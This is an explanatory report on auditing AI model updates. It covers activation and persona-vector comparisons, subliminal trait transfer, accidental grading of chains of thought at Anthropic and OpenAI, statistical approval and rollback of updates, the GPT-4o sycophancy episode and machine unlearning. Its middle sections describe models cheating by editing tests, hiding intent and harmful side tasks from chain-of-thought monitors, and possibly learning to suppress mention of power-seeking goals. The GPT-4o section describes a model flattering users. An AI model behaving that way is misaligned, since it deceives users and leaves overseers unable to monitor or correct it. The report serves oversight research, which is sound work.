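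Researchers also compare activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as they process text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that feeds generic text to the original and fine-tuned models, averages the difference in their activations over the first few tokens, and translates it into a list of related words. For example, a model fine-tuned on recipes might show a shift towards words about baking even when processing news articles. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such narrow training leaves traces in these differences that people can interpret.

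Like explanation tools, these methods can produce false differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of this for crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both models and then look for features that only one model uses. Comparing a model with itself is a sensible precaution. When *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared two identical copies of a model with 8 billion weights, its method reported no differences.

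Persona vectors measure changes in a particular trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Anthropic introduced them in 2025 as a way to monitor and control such traits, as The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and record the activations each time:

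persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (3, 0), so the trait corresponds to the first number. If an update then moves the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from (1.5, 2) to (2.1, 2.3), the model has moved 0.6 in the direction of sycophancy, which gives its developers a reason to test for sycophancy before release. They can check that the vector affects the trait by adding it to the activations and seeing whether the model becomes more sycophantic. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), such vectors have also predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning.

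*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-3. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chatbot. The vectors for evil and sycophancy lost some of their effect only when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The comparison does not show which of those answers changed the traits.

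The vectors themselves also changed direction. The earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A developer who monitors a long run with one old vector might therefore underestimate a change, and should extract a new vector from time to time.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that appear to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

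1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

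In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before the training and 50.4% after it. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions that had been present during training, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Someone who tested the student only without those instructions could easily have missed the change.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their explanation is that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved. That direction includes the changes that caused the teacher's preference. A student with different starting weights may need quite different changes to imitate the same numbers.

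Later experiments show that a shared starting point matters a great deal for number data but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did. This happened for 97% of students when teacher and student came from the same small model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. It happened for 19% when the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

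Developers often train one model from another by distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, sharing a starting point with the teacher gave students no consistent advantage. In a wider test of distillation, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of training only a small adapter, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small model. Both groups mostly studied harmless preferences for animals, so their figures don't show how readily a dangerous trait would spread.

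Even so, reading the training data is not enough for an audit, because a reader would see only lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another, so part of the signal was that some numbers appeared more often than usual. To notice this, an auditor would probably need to know which parent model the teacher came from and what that model normally produces.

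With distillation, the training text may contain nothing suspicious. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied only probabilities. A log of the text would contain the student's words, with any mention of the animal filtered out, and no sign of the teacher's preference.

An update's lineage should therefore include the parent model and any model that generated or scored the update's data. The developer would need to record each model's exact version, starting model and instructions. In the number experiment, the teacher's preference for wolves came entirely from its instructions, so an auditor who examined only its weights would have found nothing unusual. Testing the teacher's preferences may not be enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where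 in the teachers' own training documents the preference appeared. If a laboratory later discovers a fault in one model, it could use these records to find every model trained on that model's output, and test those with the same starting weights first.

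## What have undetected training errors shown?

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some graders had seen the chains of thought of several released models during reinforcement learning. Neither company had intended this, and neither noticed it until after releasing some of the models.

### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

People can supervise a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second language model read the chains of thought and caught models subverting tests in coding tasks and deceiving users. When OpenAI penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models began to hide their intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of supervision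 may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

The group-based training method described earlier shows how the damage could happen. Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program, and each time it cheats by editing the test that the repair is supposed to pass. Its chain of thought mentions this plan in only one of the four attempts. A grader that checks only the final result misses the cheating and gives all four attempts a reward of 1. Since the rewards are equal, these attempts don't change the weights.

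A grader that also sees the reasoning catches the candid attempt and gives it 0. That attempt now gets a weighting of about −1.73, and the three silent ones get about +0.58 each. The update makes the model less likely to mention cheating without making it less likely to cheat. This can happen without the model planning any deception.

### Anthropic's errors

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected two previously released models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

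Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in February, in its system card for Opus 4.6 (a document that describes a model's testing and training). Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, counts a third case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, away from the training signal seem to have caused that case.

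| Model | Episodes in which graders saw the reasoning | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | No published figure | No published list |
| Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01%, mostly late in training | Simulated users asking for long reports on misuse |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, second error | No published figure | Same error as for Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | Using a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks |

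The second error could do harm because, according to Anthropic, the reward code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. If the model's reasoning included "I'll fake this figure", a preference model might well lower the score, even if its instructions mentioned only the spreadsheet. A program that checks whether the spreadsheet is correct would not use the reasoning.

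Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible. It judged that the errors it had found in developing the model posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but acknowledged that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Opus 4.6 shows how an undetected training error can distort later explanations of a model's behavior. In one test, Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task and hide it from a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The February system card suggested two possible causes: Opus 4.6 had learned partly from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote text resembling its private reasoning in its visible replies, where graders could legitimately score it. The card listed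 only the smaller training error, so readers had no reason to consider the larger one until April. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed without retraining the model.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

In its review of Anthropic's errors, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. Its evidence was that OpenAI's models often described their intention to misbehave quite openly. In May, OpenAI disclosed in the post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made a similar mistake.

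In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood describes the findings of a draft that OpenAI shared with it. OpenAI built a system to automatically detect when training grades a chain of thought. When it scanned previous runs, it found that some graders had received the chains of thought of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

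OpenAI then looked for signs of harm in three ways:

1. It compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning. The two sets agreed about as often as scores from two graders that never saw the reasoning and had slightly different instructions.
2. It measured how easily a monitor could detect certain properties of the models' behaviour from their reasoning. This monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
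3. It deliberately trained models with graders that rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. Various amounts of this training failed to change those properties. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

The retraining is the most direct of these tests because it compares versions of the same model. The third test lets outsiders compare the experiments with the released models without knowing how much training either involved.

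The monitorability score is the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 95% of the innocent cases, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for this calculation with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so others can apply it to any model whose chain of thought they can read.

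A score like this detects broad damage well but rare changes poorly. Suppose the model stops revealing its intent in one of every thousand misbehaving cases, and the monitor would previously have caught every affected case. The share caught falls from 90% to 89.9%, and the score from 0.855 to about 0.854. Ordinary variation between tests could easily hide that drop.

### What the tests could have missed

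Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had raised about deploying the affected models. The tests make it unlikely that the grader relied heavily on the reasoning, or that the models became much harder to monitor in general.

The comparison of graders and the monitorability score don't rule out a narrower effect. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the score only in those cases. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, this would involve 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over the training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Neither check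 would be likely to reveal this.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough episodes, or had other models read enough, to notice such statements. Redwood roughly estimated a 3% chance that the training had taught the affected models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

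Even in that case, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because the model would still reason openly about harmful actions. Researchers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. They might conclude from clean transcripts that training had produced no such goals, when it had taught the model not to mention them.

A supervisor's view of the case depends heavily on trust in OpenAI. According to Redwood, OpenAI's conclusion looks very reasonable to someone who assumes that the undisclosed facts support it, somewhat weaker to someone who counts only the published evidence, and not at all convincing to someone who suspects that the company would select facts to reassure its readers. An audit trail should ideally satisfy even the most suspicious of these people, since it matters most when an outsider has reasons to doubt the developer.

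### The estimate of 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood also tried to work out how much training pressure the comparison of graders could have missed. Two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes. If so, the test could not detect a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning. Redwood then supposed that the whole reinforcement learning run contained ten trillion tokens:

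10 trillion tokens × 1.5% affected episodes × 1% changed scores = 1.5 billion tokens

On these assumptions, graders with access to the reasoning scored 150 billion tokens, and that access changed the score for up to 1.5 billion of them.

Redwood based its estimate on cautious assumptions, not on a count of actual damage. It applied the 1.5% to the entire run and assumed that each disagreement moved the score from the highest to the lowest. A one-point change on a ten-point scale would exert much less pressure. But the ten trillion tokens was only a guess. The estimate would be 150 million with one trillion tokens and 15 billion with a hundred trillion.

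To judge whether such pressure could matter, Redwood assumed that its effect is proportional to its strength and to the number of episodes. For example, if the standard deviation in reward due to the reasoning were one ten-thousandth of the total standard deviation in reward, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reward depended entirely on the reasoning. The assumption follows from the mathematics of the simplest training methods with small steps. Redwood knew of no strong evidence against it, but thought that frontier laboratories probably know much more about how weak pressure adds up in practice.

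The size of the training run therefore matters as much as the share of affected episodes. Redwood thought that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI treats the size as commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not calculate a firm upper limit on the effect.

OpenAI's experiments partly fill this gap, since nearly all of them used more affected samples than the released models did. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties they tested. But a model might learn to leave out a rare, heavily penalised statement much faster or slower than it learns to sound confident. Redwood suggested running similar experiments on statements of that kind.

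OpenAI could also answer part of the question without revealing the size of its runs. Redwood suggested publishing the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Or a developer could show the missing figures to a reviewer in confidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, received nonpublic evidence from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

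### How an error can reach later models

Fixing a grader does not undo its effects on models that have already learned from its scores, and those models may help to train others. Opus 4.6 began its training on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview learned in a similar way. In a footnote, Anthropic traces this line of models back to older ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A current model might have inherited a reluctance to reveal such content in its reasoning from a reward that Anthropic no longer uses.

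Anthropic also used some filters that could read the reasoning when it selected transcripts for fine-tuning. If such a filter removes transcripts with worrying thoughts, the next model is trained on fewer examples of reasoning that reveals them. This could have much the same effect as grading the new model's reasoning, even though no grader scores it.

OpenAI's models sometimes learn from their predecessors' outputs too, and Redwood Research expects old effects on the models' reasoning to be very hard to find retroactively. The goblin metaphors described earlier spread in a similar way, but they are easy to notice and count. An investigator looking for missing admissions has to know what the model would otherwise have written.

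Training on visible replies can also change a model's private reasoning. If a model sometimes reasons in its replies and graders penalize the content of that reasoning, training may make its private reasoning less revealing too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that this kind of spillover is a bigger cause than the accidents.

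Other training choices may also matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit faults in their coding tasks. The model's reasoning matched its actions in one run but not in the other, which included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model's behaviour. With only two runs, this result is little more than a reason to investigate further.

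More recent evidence suggests that models are also becoming harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to training errors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what appears in their reasoning. It also found that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

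This makes accidental grading less important in explaining why any particular model reveals little. Redwood warns against concentrating too much on preventing such grading, because a developer could prevent it perfectly and still end up with such a model. But accidental grading is among the few causes that a developer can eliminate completely, and doing so takes little work.

### Turning a policy into a check

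Redwood speculates that Anthropic's errors recurred because many groups were probably building training tasks in parallel, any of them could have passed the model's reasoning to a grader by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all. Anthropic had programs that looked for misbehaviour in training episodes, but a program that examines only what the model did cannot detect what the grader received.

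The simplest remedy is to read the text that graders receive. Redwood Research suggests examining 100 random examples. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none, so anyone who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the second error. At OpenAI's 1.5%, a sample of 100 would include an affected episode about 78% of the time. If an error affects 0.01% of episodes, that chance falls to about 1%, and a reviewer would need roughly 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

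Checking examples from every type of task would be a more efficient way to find rare errors. The first error in Opus 4.6 affected only requests for long reports on misuse, so checking a single example from that group might have exposed it. Redwood adds that reviewers should pay special attention to influential parts of training, such as the end.

Software can do much of this work. A program could search each grader's input for passages from the chain of thought and stop the run if it finds any. Before training starts, engineers could put a random string into the reasoning of a few test episodes and check whether it appears in the grader's input. Neither check would catch a summary of the reasoning, or reasoning that the model repeats in its visible reply.

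Redwood also proposes a test that directly measures the chain of thought's influence on the reward. Engineers take random episodes, change only the chain of thought, and grade them again. If the scores change by more than the grader's usual variation, the chain of thought is affecting the reward. A grader that reacts only to confessions of cheating would probably ignore a change of wording, so engineers should add a confession to some of the episodes.

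Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for new training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and a large laboratory's software may be harder to work with than Redwood imagines. Still, the estimated effort is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

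A new check should also cover old runs, as OpenAI's scan did. This is possible only if the developer has kept the graders' inputs, or the episodes together with the exact code that prepared them for grading. The two errors in Opus 4.6 show why a scan should look for a whole class of fault. The smaller error showed that reasoning could reach graders, and searching every type of task for the same problem might have found the larger one before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

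When a scan finds a fault, the developer can use the lineage records described earlier to identify later models trained on the affected model's output. Those links are easy to omit because the later models don't exist when the first one is finished. Someone has to add an entry each time another team uses the model's transcripts, perhaps years later.

Further training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't need a monitor to score the reasoning, so it doesn't repeat the mistake of training against one. But it cannot recover the admissions a model would have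 made during its earlier training and use, and developers may already have taken their absence as evidence that the model was safe to release.

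## How should an update be tested, approved and undone?

A developer with a new version of a model has to decide whether to replace the old one. Suppose a group of hospitals uses software that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine, and the supplier proposes a retrained version. The hospitals run both versions on the same 10,000 recent X-rays and compare the results, overall and for particular groups of patients. A named person then approves or rejects the update. After approval, a few hospitals switch first while staff watch the results, and the supplier keeps the old version ready in case those hospitals have to switch back.

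### Comparing the versions

The two versions give the same answer on 9,600 X-rays and different answers on the other 400. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one version is right on each of those 400. A panel of radiologists finds that the new version is right on 230 of them and the old version on 170. The new version therefore gets 60 more X-rays right, which raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

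If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a thousand. The comparison is so sensitive because both versions read the same X-rays. If the hospitals had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 X-rays, with both right about 90% of the time, chance would produce a gap of 0.6 points or more about one time in six.

The new version makes 170 errors on X-rays that the old version got right, which the average doesn't show. Researchers call these errors negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that they can disrupt later steps that rely on a model's answers, even when average performance improves.

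Negative flips can be common. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small language models. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, a compatibility score of 71%. Some of Qwen2.5's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer immediately and Qwen2.5 was right less than half the time. On school mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their working, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved.

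The new errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 500 of the X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients who are too ill to move:

| X-rays | Number | Versions differ | New version right | Old version right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machines | 500 | 40 | 10 | 30 | −4.0 points |
| All others | 9,500 | 360 | 220 | 140 | +0.8 points |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 230 | 170 | +0.6 points |

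Checking more groups makes it more likely that at least one will look bad by chance. With 20 separate groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The hospitals can limit that overall chance to 5% by allowing each group a rate of only 0.25%. The result for portable machines would still count, since a split as uneven as 30 to 10 occurs by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

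The person who approves the update needs to see these group results and any doubts the testers raised. Here, they might approve the new version for ordinary X-rays and keep the old one for portable machines, which would raise the overall gain to 0.8 points. The approval should state the exact version, where it may run, what drop in accuracy would end the release, and who can order a rollback. Some of these limits may already be in a pre-approved change plan.

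Keeping the old version for the cases it handles better is harder when nobody knows in advance which cases those are. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the best of three examples, a set of 164 programming problems, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points because the old model failed on problems that the new one would have solved. No single warning sign worked for every task, and they chose the signs for these examples after seeing the results.

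### Labelling only the disagreements

The radiologists had to label only 400 X-rays instead of 10,000. Where the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. The hospitals would still need a separate sample to measure how accurate each version is.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this observation into a procedure for approving updates. The developer first chooses a tolerance, the largest drop in accuracy it would accept.

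1. Both versions process live cases, and a program counts how often they differ. The difference in accuracy cannot be larger than the rate of disagreement. If that rate is clearly below the tolerance, the update passes without any labels.
2. Otherwise, the program randomly selects some of the disagreements for people to label. If each has a one-in-four chance of selection, each labelled case counts four times.
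3. The program keeps a running range of plausible values for the drop in accuracy. The update passes if the whole range falls below the tolerance and fails if the whole range is above zero.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, a compressed version of the X-ray software that differed from the original on 0.2% of cases would pass without labels. The retrained version differs on 4% of cases, so testing it would require some labels.

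In theory, the number of labels grows with d²/t², where d is the rate of disagreement and t is the tolerance. With a random sample of all cases, it grows with d/t². The random sample therefore needs roughly 1/d times as many labels, or about 25 times as many for the X-ray software.

Balachandran tested the procedure by replaying recorded data for 715 pairs of simple classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. In the main tests, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, harmless updates needed a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when people labelled every case. The procedure caught 651 of the 660 updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points, and never raised a false alarm. One harmful change, a form of compression that an engineer might have considered routine, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

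The cases to label must be selected at random, before anyone knows the right answers. If staff add cases because patients have complained, the estimate will be biased. The procedure also needs a clear definition of agreement. It works for outputs such as "urgent" and "routine", but two chatbots almost never write identical replies. Balachandran excludes open-ended text whose quality a person or another model has to judge.

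### Release to a few users

An update that does well on recorded cases may still do badly in use, so developers often begin with a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test in which the developer randomly assigns users to the current software or the new version, and blocks the release if the new version does significantly worse. The developer wants to stop the test as soon as a problem appears, to limit the harm to users of the new version.

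The error rates of ordinary statistical tests hold only if the developer looks at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 19% of the time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) explains that Netflix had used ordinary tests extensively for canary releases, and that this problem, known as peeking, led it to develop sequential tests.

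A sequential test remains valid however often people check the results. One way to build one is to imagine a series of bets. A bettor starts with £1 and, before each labelled disagreement, stakes 10% of the money at even odds on the new version being right. A win multiplies the money by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If the versions are equally good, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how long it lasts. With 230 wins and 170 losses, the £1 becomes about £55, so the hospitals could conclude that the new version is better. They could detect harm with a second series of bets, on the old version being right.

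Balachandran's running range relies on the same principle. Its guarantee weakens if the cases change during the test. The range should miss the true value in at most 5% of trials, but it missed in 6.4% when the change was gradual and 15.9% when it came in bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases largely solved the problem.

### A budget for errors

Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If a developer proposes 50 harmful updates over several years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With ten harmful updates, it is 40%.

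The developer can instead set an error budget, such as a 5% chance of passing any harmful update in the whole series, and divide it among the updates. With 50 updates, each gets 0.1%. If the developer doesn't know how many updates there will be, the shares can shrink over time. Balachandran suggests making them proportional to 1/k² for update number k. The first three would be about 3%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and the total would never exceed 5%. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically as the limit tightens, so going from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles it.

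Medical researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline through repeated approvals. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control errors across the series of approvals. Policies that controlled these errors limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes.

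An error budget doesn't prevent every kind of decline. If the tolerance is one point per update, twenty updates that each lower accuracy by half a point can all pass, and together they would lower it by ten points. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed earlier one. Changing conditions are another difficulty. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that many guarantees assume the data stay the same over the whole period.

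### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Error budgets limit mistakes due to chance, but they do not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

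OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

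The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, but did not name the person who made it.

The trial with users was a weak check because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had been used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would score well on that measure. More users or better statistics would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

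OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. A slower release might have exposed the problem while fewer people were using the new version, but only if OpenAI had looked at something other than whether users liked that version.

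OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the scores are good. It also admitted it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### A product updated several times a day

Cursor's models also learn from users' reactions, but far more often. The model that suggests edits handles over 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that a version trained on this feedback made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

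Cursor now also applies the method to Composer. In a comparison on real users, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A single five-hour update presumably changes these figures much less. Cursor tests each checkpoint for significant declines before releasing it, but these tests could easily miss a small decline.

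One update every five hours would be about 1,750 a year. If Cursor divided a 5% error budget equally among them, each would get about 0.003%. According to the logarithmic rule, testing each update would then take only about three times as many labels as a single test at 5%. Time is a bigger problem, because people would have to label the cases within five hours. Feedback may also become slower. Users now respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for several hours before a user looks at the result. By then, Cursor may already have replaced the version that did the work.

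Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward is effectively a bug report. They say that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly reflects what users want. The GPT-4o case shows how important that condition is. Cursor can check later whether an edit stayed in the code, which is better evidence of quality than an immediate click, but a programmer may keep code that contains a security flaw.

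### What a rollback cannot undo

To return to an earlier version, a developer needs its weights and the matching code, settings and instructions. Even then, the old version may perform poorly if conditions have changed since it was trained. For example, if hospitals have replaced their X-ray machines, an older model that reads X-rays may do worse on the new images than the faulty update did. Developers should test a rollback before they need one.

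A rollback also leaves past decisions in place. If the new X-ray software marked an urgent case as routine, the hospital still has to call the patient back after restoring the old version. Hospitals can use their logs to find the X-rays that the withdrawn version read, run the old version on them, and ask radiologists to review the cases where the two differ. If the versions disagree on 4% of X-rays, radiologists would review 400 of every 10,000. This check would miss errors that both versions made, but the update did not cause those.

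Data from the withdrawn version can also influence later training. If Cursor withdrew a Composer checkpoint but kept the data from users' interactions with it, the next update could bring back some of the same behaviour. The developer can exclude such data only if its logs show which version produced them. Similarly, if a chatbot stores memories of its users, the restored version may still read notes that the withdrawn one wrote.

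A rollback changes only the system that uses the restored checkpoint. Other models may already have learned from the withdrawn version's output, as with OpenAI's goblin metaphors, and some of those models may belong to other companies.

### Machine unlearning

Developers use machine unlearning to try to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model while keeping the rest of what it has learned. Many unlearning methods are a response to privacy laws that let people ask for their data to be deleted.

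The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted examples. Developers can reduce the work by splitting the data among several smaller models and retraining only those that used the deleted examples, though this usually makes the combined system less accurate. Approximate methods instead adjust the finished weights. They aim to produce a model that nobody could reliably tell from a retrained one. Researchers express this as a limit that must hold for any property a model might have:

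chance that the unlearned model has it ≤ e^ε × chance that a retrained model has it + δ

The same limit must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no property can be more than about 11% more likely in one model than in the other. If ε is 50, the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested how well several methods meet this standard. In each trial, they trained a model on a random half of a set of data batches, along with other data, and then applied an unlearning method to that half. An auditor examined the model and guessed which batches were in that half. The better the guesses, the larger ε must be. For methods with mathematical guarantees, the audit showed only that ε was above a very small value. For popular methods without guarantees, such as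 further training on the remaining data, it often showed that ε was above 50.

A good result in this audit doesn't prove that a method works, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, so a person who asked a company to delete their data could not run it alone.

Examining the weights cannot show whether a company carried out a deletion request either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different datasets can produce the same model. The earlier one-weight model, which learned the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, had a weight of 3. If someone asks for the value 3 to be deleted, retraining on 1, 2 and 6 gives a weight of 3 again. A company that complied and one that ignored the request would have identical models. The paper concludes that a company can only show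 that it used a particular unlearning procedure, and only if that procedure allows outsiders to check it.

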